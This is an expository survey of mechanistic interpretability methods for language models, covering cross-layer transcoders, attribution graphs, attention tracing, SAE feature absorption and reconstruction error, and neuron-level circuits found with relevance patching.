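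A CLT takes more compute to train than a per-layer transcoder because each latent has about half as many decoder vectors as the model has layers, instead of just one. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training would take 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, for a CLT on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and about 3,800 hours for a larger CLT on the 9-billion-parameter version. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s and released the code.

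### From a substitute model to a graph

Replacing the outputs of all the MLPs with the CLT's predictions gives a replacement model. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard, because the researchers kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement model that differs from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer, and its errors compound from layer to layer.

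The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators, and hold both fixed. At every layer and token they also add back the CLT's error, y − ŷ, as a constant. These steps guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere.

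In this local model, the only nonlinearities left are the latents' own thresholds, so the direct effect of one latent on another is linear:

edge from s to t = zₛ × Σ over ℓ [ dₛ(ℓ) · J(ℓ→t) · eₜ ]

The sum runs from the layer where s reads to the layer before t. The vector dₛ(ℓ) is what s writes at layer ℓ, and eₜ is the direction t responds to. J(ℓ→t) is the linear map that carries a vector from layer ℓ to t, through the residual stream and the attention heads with their patterns held fixed. If s has activation 5 and writes to three layers before t, with effects on t of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 per unit of activation, the edge weight is 5 × 0.6 = 3. A graph of per-layer latents could need three nodes and three edges to represent the same influence.

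The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the latents active at each token, the candidate next tokens, and error nodes, which stand for the constants that the researchers added back. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to one stops there.

In one case study, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the simplified graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate latents that promote each word's initial in the right position. These then activate latents that promote "DAG". The graph is close to what a reader would hope for, but it took a lot of pruning and grouping to produce.

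### Seven steps for Copenhagen

The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which should continue with "Denmark", is the clearest example of the effect of merging. With per-layer transcoders, the graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces the whole path with latents at layer 1.

A plausible reason for this repetition is that the model has to keep a feature from fading as the residual stream grows. In many models, the length of the residual stream vector grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer, and each block divides its input by a measure of that length. Suppose the Copenhagen direction has strength 1 when the stream has length 10, so the next block receives it at 0.1. Once the stream has grown to length 40, a later block would receive the same direction at 0.025. To keep it at 0.1, the layers in between have to raise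 its strength to 4. Ameisen and colleagues observed this growth in their 18-layer model and think it explains many chains of near-identical latents. If they are right, the seven Copenhagen latents mostly keep one piece of information strong enough for later layers to use, and a graph that merges them into one node omits little that a reader needs.

Merging also makes tracing more robust, because a path through per-layer latents breaks at any layer whose dictionary lacks a Copenhagen latent.

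But one step in the same per-layer graph is harder to dismiss as repetition. Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the original model does it too, the CLT graph is wrong about the mechanism, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. Only perturbing both models can settle the question.

### What the scores reward

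To compare whole graphs, the researchers measure how much each node influences the output along all possible paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix A. The entries of A² then give the strengths of all two-step paths, those of A³ the three-step paths, and so on. Because no path in the graph returns to its start, the sum is finite:

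B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Each entry of B gives a node's influence on an output token. Average path length, the replacement score and the completeness score are all calculated from this matrix. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that runs from the input tokens entirely through latents, rather than starting at an error node. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from latents or tokens, with more weight given to nodes with more influence (*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, 2026). Both scores are ideally 1. The completeness score is different from the completeness measured by ablation.

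For the 18-layer model, with 10 million latents in each kind of transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues give these figures:

| | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Path length can explain why the replacement scores differ so much while the completeness scores hardly differ. If every node in a graph gets 80% of its input from latents or tokens and 20% from errors, the completeness score is 0.8 however long the paths are. But the share of input that avoids errors over a path of k steps is 0.8^k, which shrinks as paths get longer. With the path lengths and completeness scores in the table, this gives 0.8^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the per-layer transcoders, close to the replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

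This calculation is crude because it gives every path the average length, but it suggests that the CLT explains about as much at each step as per-layer transcoders do and gets most of its advantage from having fewer steps. The shorter path is better in every way if the missing steps were seven copies of the Copenhagen feature. But if some of them were real intermediate conclusions, the replacement score is higher because the graph leaves them out.

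The scores also use absolute values, so a path that promotes the answer and a path that suppresses it both count as explained, even if the two cancel. A latent that nobody can label counts as much as one with an obvious meaning. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These are well above Anthropic's figures, but the models differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about whose graphs are better.

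Researchers also can't simply train for a high score. Draye and colleagues found that this gave unstable results, and they minimise prediction error instead. However, a lower error does not always mean a higher score. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, a nested SAE had a slightly larger error than an ordinary one (0.167 against 0.162) but did better on both scores.

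### Supernodes

Even with features merged across layers, the graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, far too many to read. The researchers' default pruning keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, which leaves about one node in ten and one edge in 500. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

They therefore group latents by hand into what they call supernodes. In the acronym example, three latents are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, it matters only that the word begins with D, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers draw them as one box. In other cases, they group latents that promote similar words or are active in similar contexts. The criterion depends on the claim they want to illustrate. Some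 groups include latents with several unrelated meanings, such as one in the Michael Jordan group that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

An earlier attempt to automate the grouping tried, for example, clustering latents by their outputs or connections, but no automatic method covered all the groupings needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a later attempt. Its pipeline first keeps the most influential latents until they account for 95% of total influence, which typically reduces 600 to 5,000 latents to between 200 and 700 that still have to be grouped.

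The need for supernodes shows a considerable limitation of CLTs. A CLT can combine a feature's contributions from different layers, but it doesn't stop the dictionary from splitting that feature into several latents. Ameisen and colleagues tested this with twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". A latent for "say 'during'" should have been active on all twelve, but each latent was active on only some of them. Latents also seemed to become more specific as the CLT grew. A smaller CLT would split features less but also capture less of the model's computation.

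Ameisen and colleagues suggest that an individual latent, though meant to match one feature, is often best seen as a partial contributor to some component of the mechanism. They expect a solution to need dictionaries with several levels of generality, so that "say 'during'" and its more specific variants can coexist. For now, grouping latents by hand takes a lot of work and probably loses information. It also makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism holds for other prompts, because a different subset of the group may be active on each.

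There is also no figure for how much of the model's behaviour the simplified, readable diagrams explain. The replacement score of 0.61 is for an unpruned graph that nobody could read. The researchers deliberately did not score the simplified diagrams, because they omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as latents that only register that the prompt is a maths problem.

### Interference in the global weights

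An attribution graph describes one prompt. The fixed weights between transcoder latents, also called global weights, hold for every prompt. With a CLT, the one from latent s to latent t is

V = (sum of the vectors that s writes before t's layer) · eₜ

Reading these weights directly would give a single circuit for all inputs, without comparing hundreds of graphs, but the largest weights are often meaningless. Millions of latents share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so nearly every latent overlaps somewhat with every other, and two latents that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. Researchers call these interference weights. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a latent that promotes the names of games, many had no clear relation to games. In a larger sample covering about 150 million tokens, many of the largest positive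 weights connected latents that were never active together.

Their remedy is to scale each weight by how often, and how strongly, the two latents are active together:

corrected weight = V × (average of zₛ × zₜ) / (average of zₜ)

Suppose latent t has a weight of 5 from one latent that is never active when t is, and a weight of 0.5 from another whose average activation is 4 when t is active. Multiplying each weight by that average activation gives corrected weights of 0 and 2, so the second connection ranks higher. With this correction, many more of the game latent's top connections made sense.

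The correction can promote connections whose original weights are tiny, so the result depends heavily on which latents occur together and less on the model's weights. It also handles inhibition badly. If one latent always silences another, the two are never active together, so the correction gives their connection a weight of zero, even though it may be the most important one.

Restricting the domain to addition worked better. The researchers ran all 10,000 prompts of the form a + b, with both numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only latents active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For example, a latent that promotes numbers ending in 5 receives input from latents for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. A global circuit seems feasible for such a narrow task.

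The prospects are less clear for language in general. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call interference a central obstacle to moving from single-prompt graphs to global circuits, and say they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid it. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as about 331 million direct weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight could only make predictions worse.

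Turner, Wu and Batson then removed weights in order of how little each affected the model's output. Removing 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, so most of the weights hardly matter. But about 48% of the weights in a random sample improved the model's predictions on average, and even a strict count left tens of millions of useful weights for a single-layer model. They conclude that removing interference won't be enough, and that a readable global circuit probably requires different units.

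### Why the model attended there

Like the transcoder circuits of Dunefsky and colleagues, attribution graphs do not show why a head attended to a particular token. Sometimes this hardly matters, but in other cases, Ameisen and colleagues say, it makes the graph essentially useless. For example, when Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but leaves out the interesting part, how the model found the right word to copy.

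Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supply much of the missing part. A head's attention score (before the softmax step that turns scores into an attention pattern) is a product of the stream at the token that attends, a fixed matrix W, and the stream at the token it might attend to. If an SAE rewrites both streams as sums of latents, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

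score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ × gⱼ × (vᵢ · W · vⱼ) + terms for constants and errors

Here fᵢ is the activation of latent i at the attending token, and gⱼ is the activation of latent j at the other token. The largest terms show which pair of latents contributed most to the head's attention. A second calculation divides each edge between latents at different tokens into the contributions of individual heads. These contributions add up, so an edge can represent the combined effect of several heads and still show which ones contributed.

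In the Aunt Sally example, one set of heads marked "Sally" as a word that follows "Aunt". All the important heads in that set responded mainly to the same pair of latents, "first name" on one side and "title before a name" on the other, so a reader loses little by treating them as a unit. Later heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents inside those heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. This required changing between 3% and 10% of the heads. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, changing fewer than half as many was enough. The researchers attribute the difference to other heads compensating, as in the self-repair found in ablation studies.

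Another case is less favourable to merging heads. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, but the researchers found no clear sign that it first works out the banana's colour and then compares it with yellow. One group of heads attends strongly from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another does so when they don't. Amplifying the output of even one such head could reverse the answer, and amplifying several together had a stronger effect. The same heads helped to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. Kamath and colleagues speculate that the heads that respond to a match each test a different aspect of the statement. If so, merging them into a single node would hide how the model checks the answer.

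Explaining attention also weakens the case for CLTs. Between two distant latents, information can pass through a head at each layer or skip that layer's heads. With 16 heads per layer and five layers, there are 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, possible routes, even before counting the different tokens a route can visit. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and traced edges only between neighbouring layers. This makes the MLP edges nonlinear, and a feature that persists through ten layers again takes up ten nodes, the repetition that CLTs were meant to remove. The team also tried putting SAEs on the attention outputs alongside transcoders, which could have kept the merging, but the errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the graphs.

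Their method explains individual attention scores better than it explains the final pattern, in which tokens compete for a head's attention. They have no automatic way to find the latents that kept a head from attending elsewhere. They also label heads from single prompts, and don't expect the labelled role to be a head's only one. Two later projects take other approaches. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for investigating individual heads, modelled on displays that show what a latent responds to across a large body of text. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes a way to split the space in which a head compares tokens into a few interpretable parts, including some for categories of meaning.

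### Reading a large graph

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs take considerable time and effort to understand, even with merged latents, pruning, supernodes and an interactive viewer. They describe their published case studies as simplified accounts of an already partial picture.

Sometimes the graph has no useful path to follow. In one case, Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. A dictionary is likely to do worst on unusual text like this, where an explanation would be especially valuable.

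In other cases, the explanation depends on a latent being inactive. Haiku has latents that promote "can't answer", and latents for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model confidently invents an answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" latents were inactive, but an attribution graph shows only active latents by default. The researchers found the inactive latents by comparing prompts about a known person with prompts about an invented one, which works if someone already suspects what to compare.

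Labels can be wrong even when every node is present. For addition, the researchers could check their labels exactly by plotting each latent's activity over all 10,000 sums. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based on ordinary text examples. For instance, they had labelled a latent "the sum ends in 5" when it represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The two labels place the latent at different steps of the calculation. Most behaviours outside arithmetic have no complete table of inputs that would expose such an error.

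## The case that feature circuits are too diffuse to explain behaviour

Transcoders, cross-layer latents and supernodes are all ways of getting a small graph out of a large one. Sceptics doubt that the small graph says much about the model. In its strongest form, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's behaviour depends on many weak contributions, so no short list of units can account for it.
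2. Learned dictionaries split some features and absorb others, so the latents in a circuit are often fragments of features.
3. What a circuit leaves out is not noise. It affects the output, or would do so if the circuit's own units changed.
4. Therefore, a small circuit reflects the search's preference for small circuits and not the model's mechanism.

### Many weak contributions

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, asked whether one can extract a single skill from a general model by keeping only the neurons that the skill uses. They began with small networks and an artificial task. Each input has 18 task bits, plus six control bits that each select a different group of three task bits. The network has to classify the total number of ones in the selected groups as odd or even. One skill combines the first three groups, and another combines the last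 three.

The researchers ranked the neurons by how much ablating each one changed the loss on one of these skills. They removed the least important neurons and briefly retrained the network on that skill. If the two skills used separate neurons, this would have preserved one and destroyed the other. In many networks, part of the other skill survived too. The overlap varied a lot with the random seed, and in some networks the other skill disappeared permanently.

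They then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, aiming to keep its ability to predict Python code. The loss rose quickly even when they removed a small share of the neurons, though retraining repaired much of the damage. After moderate retraining, pruning random components worked as well as pruning those with the lowest attribution scores. If the model's knowledge of Python sat in a distinct set of neurons, random pruning should have done worse.

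This fits the premise but is weak evidence for it. The attribution scores matched true ablation effects only moderately well, and Michaud and colleagues say that a better pruning method might separate skills more cleanly. Retraining may also hide differences between the pruned models. Predicting Python involves a large number of behaviours, but a feature circuit is supposed to explain just one. Pruning neurons also can't show whether a skill is spread over many latents.

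Contributions to the model's output look even more spread out. According to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), thousands of components lower the score of every next token in every context. But they lower the runner-up's score no differently from that of an unlikely token. Much of this effect is also constant, with the components' average effects over all positions accounting for about half of the total in GPT-2 and a quarter in Gemma-3 and Qwen. A circuit that explains why the model chose one token over another can omit anything that affects both equally, so counting every component with some effect exaggerates the spread.

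### Fragments of features

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a feature whose correct value is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They gave models prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and looked for SAE latents that track the letter. For comparison, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to the same activations with labelled examples. No SAE they tested on Gemma-2-2B had latents that identified first letters as well as the probes did.

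Feature splitting, in which several latents each cover some cases of a single feature, is one cause of diffuse circuits. In one SAE, one latent responds to words starting with a lower-case "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". This split does little harm to interpretability, since both latents are easy to label and a reader can draw them as one node.

Absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE has a latent that appears to mean "starts with S" and is active on most words that do. On "short", it is inactive, and a latent for the word "short" is active instead. This latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main latent's is, but its activation is about five times as strong, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent normally would. Ablating it had by far the largest effect of any latent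 on the model's answer for "short". When the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption follows from the way SAEs are trained. The word "short" starts with S, so an accurate dictionary would activate two latents on it, one for the word and one for starting with S. If the "short" latent also includes the S direction, that latent alone gives an equally good reconstruction with a lower sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they were independent, but when one feature occurred only together with a more common one, the latent for the common feature did not activate whenever the rarer one was present.

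Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, several hundred in all, and it was more frequent in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably undercounts it, because it requires that the main latents not activate at all and that a single other latent dominate. They warn that, because of absorption, a circuit may need many more latents than expected. A circuit for "starts with S" would need the general latent and a separate latent for every absorbed word. Each of these separate latents matters on few prompts, so a search that averages over prompts would tend to drop them.

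### When the average circuit misses the main latent

A follow-up experiment tested for such omissions on words that start with E. It used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and an SAE with about 16,000 latents on the residual stream at layer 5. The output measure was the logit for "E" minus the average logit for the other 25 letters.

Across 5,000 prompts, two latents had average attributions about ten times higher than any other latent's. A search for a small circuit would probably keep those two and ablate the rest. Yet in about 20% of the prompts, a third latent had the highest attribution. This happened with the token "Env", for example.

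To check whether the third latent was a near-copy of one of the main two, the experimenters measured the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) between the directions the latents write. The third latent had a similarity above 0.025 with either main latent in only 6% of the failures. Nearly a quarter of all latents in the dictionary exceed that threshold, so the latents that took over were less likely than latents in general to resemble the main two.

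Ordinary absorption doesn't explain this well, because an absorbing latent should contain part of the direction it absorbed, as the "short" latent did. The experimenters suggest that the third latents may be backups that promote "E" when the main two do not. They also consider a form of absorption in which a latent takes over another's effect on the output, but this would not reduce the SAE's sparsity penalty, so it is unclear why training would produce it. They tested neither idea. Alternatively, a latent for "Env" may only identify the token, with later layers determining its first letter.

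The experimenters ranked latents but did not run the model with only two of them, so the experiment does not show how often the small circuit would give the wrong answer. The main latents could still contribute much of the effect on prompts where they rank second and third.

### One attribute in ten pieces, another missing

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found related faults in the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small has to name Mary as the person John gave a drink to. They described each prompt by three attributes: the name that is the right answer, the name that is repeated, and which of the two comes first. From these they built a dictionary by hand to compare with SAEs. The direction for "the repeated name is John", for instance, is the average activation on prompts where that is true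 minus the average over all prompts. Any activation in the circuit is then approximately

activation ≈ overall average + v(answer) + v(repeated name) + v(order)

SAEs trained on the same task split the order of the names into ten or more latents, although order has only two possible values. This is called over-splitting. Each latent was active on a small, mostly separate set of prompts that had nothing obvious in common. Latents from different training runs and datasets resembled each other more than expected by chance, so overfitting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Makelov and colleagues also constructed a toy case in which an SAE with many random latents has a lower training loss than one with the two correct latents.

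The researchers called the other fault occlusion. One of the Name Mover heads uses information about both names to determine where it attends, and ablating either name's information changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The SAEs learned clear latents for many of the answer names but very few for the repeated names. The directions for answer names were slightly longer, which seems to have been enough to hide the directions for repeated names. The more the researchers shortened the answer-name directions, the more latents the SAEs learned for repeated names.

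A circuit built from these latents could contain ten unlabelled nodes for the order of the names and none for the repeated name, even though the head uses both. Changing an attribute through the SAEs was also hard. SAEs trained on ordinary web text often required changes to 32 or more latents before the model's behaviour shifted noticeably, while the hand-built dictionary required one swap.

### What the dictionary fails to reconstruct

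Activity that no latent represents could simply be noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a matrix B that predicts the SAE's error from the activation x as accurately as a linear map can, which divides the activation into three parts:

x = SAE(x) + Bx + remainder

About half of the error was predictable in this way, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The size of the error was even more predictable, and large dictionaries tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones, so the error was not just random noise.

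The remainder is a bigger problem for circuits. As dictionaries grew, it stayed roughly constant in the middle layers the researchers studied most closely, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. Suppose a small dictionary misses 25% of the variance, and the remainder makes up 10 percentage points of that. If the pattern holds, a wider dictionary with equally few active latents will still miss at least 10%. Allowing more active latents shrank the remainder, but it would also increase the number of candidate nodes for a circuit on every prompt.

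Engels and colleagues also tried a better method of choosing which latents to activate, which reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the remainder. SAEs they trained on the remainder did somewhat worse, and had less interpretable latents, than SAEs trained on the predictable part. The remainder therefore probably contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn.

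Adding either part of the error back to the SAE's reconstruction reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. This result is an average over ordinary text, so a particular behaviour might depend on the error much more or much less. For subject-verb agreement, Marks and colleagues had already found that removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model.

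### What appears after ablation

Backup behaviour causes a different kind of omission, because the missing units may have good latents. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* looked for it in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text, at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, and so did heads in models of other sizes and families. The effect is therefore not limited to the indirect-object task, though the repair was usually incomplete.

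Self-repair makes it unclear which units belong in the circuit. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the part responsible for an answer is the attention layer that produces it in the intact model or the circuits that compensate when that layer is removed. Search methods can miss the compensating units. The causal path-tracing method in *Skill Path* (2024) recovered most of the known types of head in the indirect-object circuit but not the backup heads.

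If backups are counterweights that already oppose the answer in the intact model, as Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue, a search can find some of them without ablating anything else. In Qwen2.5-7B, one such neuron reduced the margin in favour of the right verdict by 5.7, when the whole model's margin was 18.8. A search that keeps only helpful units would omit this neuron, but one that ranks units by the absolute size of their effect could include it. Part of the omission is therefore a fixable fault of the search method.

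### Does a small circuit prove anything?

Alex Gibson, in an online discussion of sparse explanations, objects to the assumption that a good explanation must be small. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Gibson sees no reason why a correct explanation of an output couldn't involve all of them. When a search fails to find a small circuit for some task, Gibson concludes that tracing circuits doesn't explain the model's behaviour, even when it does produce a small circuit. Other people tend to conclude only that the method failed on that task.

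Another participant replied that a layer can perform more computations than it has neurons only if few of them are in use at once, at least with known construction methods. Gibson answered that "few" needs a number. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons. If it performed 50,000 computations and used 1% of them on each input, 500 would still be in use, too many for a readable graph.

Gibson's point is about what a small circuit can prove, and it is not evidence that typical behaviours involve every head. A component that is always involved may still have a short description. In one analysis of an attention layer's weights, two simple pieces captured attention to the previous token, and both were in use on almost every token. Interpretation would become difficult if many such mechanisms operated in the same layer all the time.

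*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model contains two different circuits that both give the full model's answer on every input in a dataset. The proof uses the top token's lead over the runner-up. If the lead is 2 logits and running the circuit alone changes every logit by less than 1, the same token still wins. A search that stops at the first small circuit to pass this test would miss the other. The test is lenient, however, because it covers only the top token, not the rest of the distribution.

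*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits that kept about 30% of the edges in Pythia-70M and about 3% in Pythia-1.4B. The larger model's circuits still retained 83% to 94% of its accuracy, but they reproduced its predicted probabilities less closely than the smaller model's circuits did. KL divergence, which measures how far a circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's, was about 0.25 in the smaller model and between 0.51 and 0.65 in the larger one. The larger model also has many more edges, so 3% of them may still be a lot.

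A circuit that captured the mechanism should reproduce the model's mistakes too. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines a gap between how well circuits preserve correct answers and how well they reproduce errors. It compares errors with correct answers that the model preferred by a similar margin, to test whether narrow margins explain the gap.

### Replies to the argument

Defenders of circuits can point out that a dominant core is enough for many purposes. Ahmad and colleagues measured how strongly four models favoured the right verdict on true and false statements. They then gave one or two neurons the values those neurons take on the opposite statement:

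| Model | Core neurons | Margin for the right verdict | Margin with the core reversed | Core's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 57% |

These models have hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons, so the result seriously weakens the premise about many weak contributions, at least for this simple task. It also supports the premise about omissions, because with the core reversed, every model still favoured the right verdict on average, by almost half the original margin. Knowing the core may be enough to decide where to monitor a verdict, but anyone who wants to be sure of changing it also needs to know about the rest.

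The "starts with E" experiment covers one letter, one layer and one dictionary, so its 20% failure rate may not hold elsewhere. This weakens the premise about fragments only slightly, because the evidence for absorption comes from hundreds of SAEs across three model families. Almost all of that evidence concerns spelling, however.

Better dictionaries would be a stronger reply. The hand-built dictionary of Makelov and colleagues described each activation with three directions. Changing one of them gave the same prediction as replacing the activations entirely more than 80% of the time. The ten fragments therefore came from the SAE, and the model's own representation was compact. This counts against the premise about fragments if it is meant to apply to dictionaries in general. For this task, it also counts against the premise about many weak contributions. However, the evidence comes from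 one task and one model, and the researchers had to know in advance the relevant attributes, which an SAE is supposed to discover.

Chanin and colleagues found that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity was not enough to prevent absorption. They place more hope in dictionaries that represent general and specific features together, and in training a second SAE on the directions of the first. Training a second SAE this way has split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense component to the dictionary for activity that a sparse sum cannot describe. This might reduce the error, but it would add a dense part to the circuit.

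These replies do little to weaken the premise that omissions matter, but the conclusion goes further than the premises allow. A search's bias toward small circuits can explain why it returned one, but not why ablating a few of the circuit's nodes abolishes the behaviour, as it did in the agreement circuits of Marks and colleagues. Those nodes cause the behaviour regardless of the search's bias, although ablating them cannot show that the other nodes and arrows in the graph are right.

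## The case for using the model's own neurons

Splitting, absorption and reconstruction errors come from learned dictionaries, so a circuit made of the model's own MLP neurons avoids them. Such a circuit needs no error nodes, because its nodes are numbers the model computes, and researchers can trace it without first training a dictionary. Researchers adopted dictionaries largely because neuron circuits seemed too big to read. Arora and colleagues attribute that impression to two choices in earlier experiments: which numbers researchers counted as neurons, and how they estimated each neuron's effect.

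### Activations and outputs

Most current open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, have gated MLPs. A gated MLP multiplies its input x by two matrices, G and U, combines the results, and multiplies by a third matrix, W, called the down-projection:

h = SiLU(G · x) ⊙ (U · x)

m = W · h

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones almost to zero. The entries of h are the neurons' activations, and m is the MLP's output. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, h has 14,336 entries and m has 4,096.

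The activations have a privileged basis, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, suppose two ReLU neurons have inputs 1 and −1. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the input by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). This is a reason to expect features to line up with individual neurons, but it doesn't apply to the coordinates of m, which goes straight into the residual stream, where one could rotate the axes freely.

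A single neuron also writes to nearly every coordinate of m, so a behaviour that depended on one neuron would need one node in a circuit of activations but could need thousands in a circuit of output coordinates. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs when they used integrated gradients for attribution on the agreement sentences of Marks and colleagues. This removes much of the reported gap between neurons and SAE latents, although the latents were still somewhat sparser.

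### Relevance patching

The rest of the gap came from the attribution method. In a deep network, gradients give noisy estimates of a unit's effect. Integrated gradients reduce the noise but require ten backward passes. Relevance patching (RelP) requires only one, because it simplifies the model that the gradient passes through.

One first runs the model normally on an input. During the backward pass, one then treats three quantities from that run as constants: the number that each normalisation step divides by, each attention pattern, and the factor by which SiLU scales its input. Normalisation, attention and SiLU are then all linear. A unit's score is

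score = (change in activation) × (gradient of the output measure in the simplified model)

The remaining nonlinearity, the product inside the gated MLP, would distort the scores. With SiLU's factor held constant at c, a neuron's activation is c × g × u, where g and u are its entries in G · x and U · x. Suppose c = 1, g = 3 and u = 4, so the activation is 12. The gradient with respect to g is 4, so g gets a credit of 3 × 4 = 12. The same calculation gives u a credit of 12, so the credits add up to 24, twice the activation. A path through five gated MLPs would get 2⁵ = 32 times too much credit. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such product, which makes the credits in this example add up to 12.

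*RelP* checks the scores against the true effect of swapping in activations from another prompt, using 100 pairs of prompts for the indirect-object task. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores had a correlation of 0.956 with the true effects, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution. But in the MIB benchmark, where the units are whole attention heads and MLPs, Arora and colleagues found that RelP and a simpler gradient method had the same average error on Llama 3.1, 0.08. Like attribution graphs, circuits found with RelP leave the attention patterns unexplained.

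### Two hundred neurons for agreement

For each of the four kinds of agreement sentence, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to rank the units in Llama 3.1 8B and 40 held-out pairs to test the resulting circuits. They kept the highest-ranked units, replaced all other units of the same kind with their average activations, and repeated this for circuits of different sizes. With RelP, about 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, which matches the sparsity of SAEs trained on the MLP outputs.

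The result held up when the researchers varied the test. Neurons remained the sparsest units when the ranking used single sentences instead of pairs, and when the researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero instead of its average. Circuits of activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of outputs in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and substantially smaller in the 9-billion-parameter version. Using a wider SAE with the smaller model did not make the latent circuits much sparser.

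However, the test ablates only MLP neurons and leaves every attention head intact. The 200 neurons therefore account for the MLPs' share of the behaviour, and a full circuit must also include the heads that carry the subject's number to the verb.

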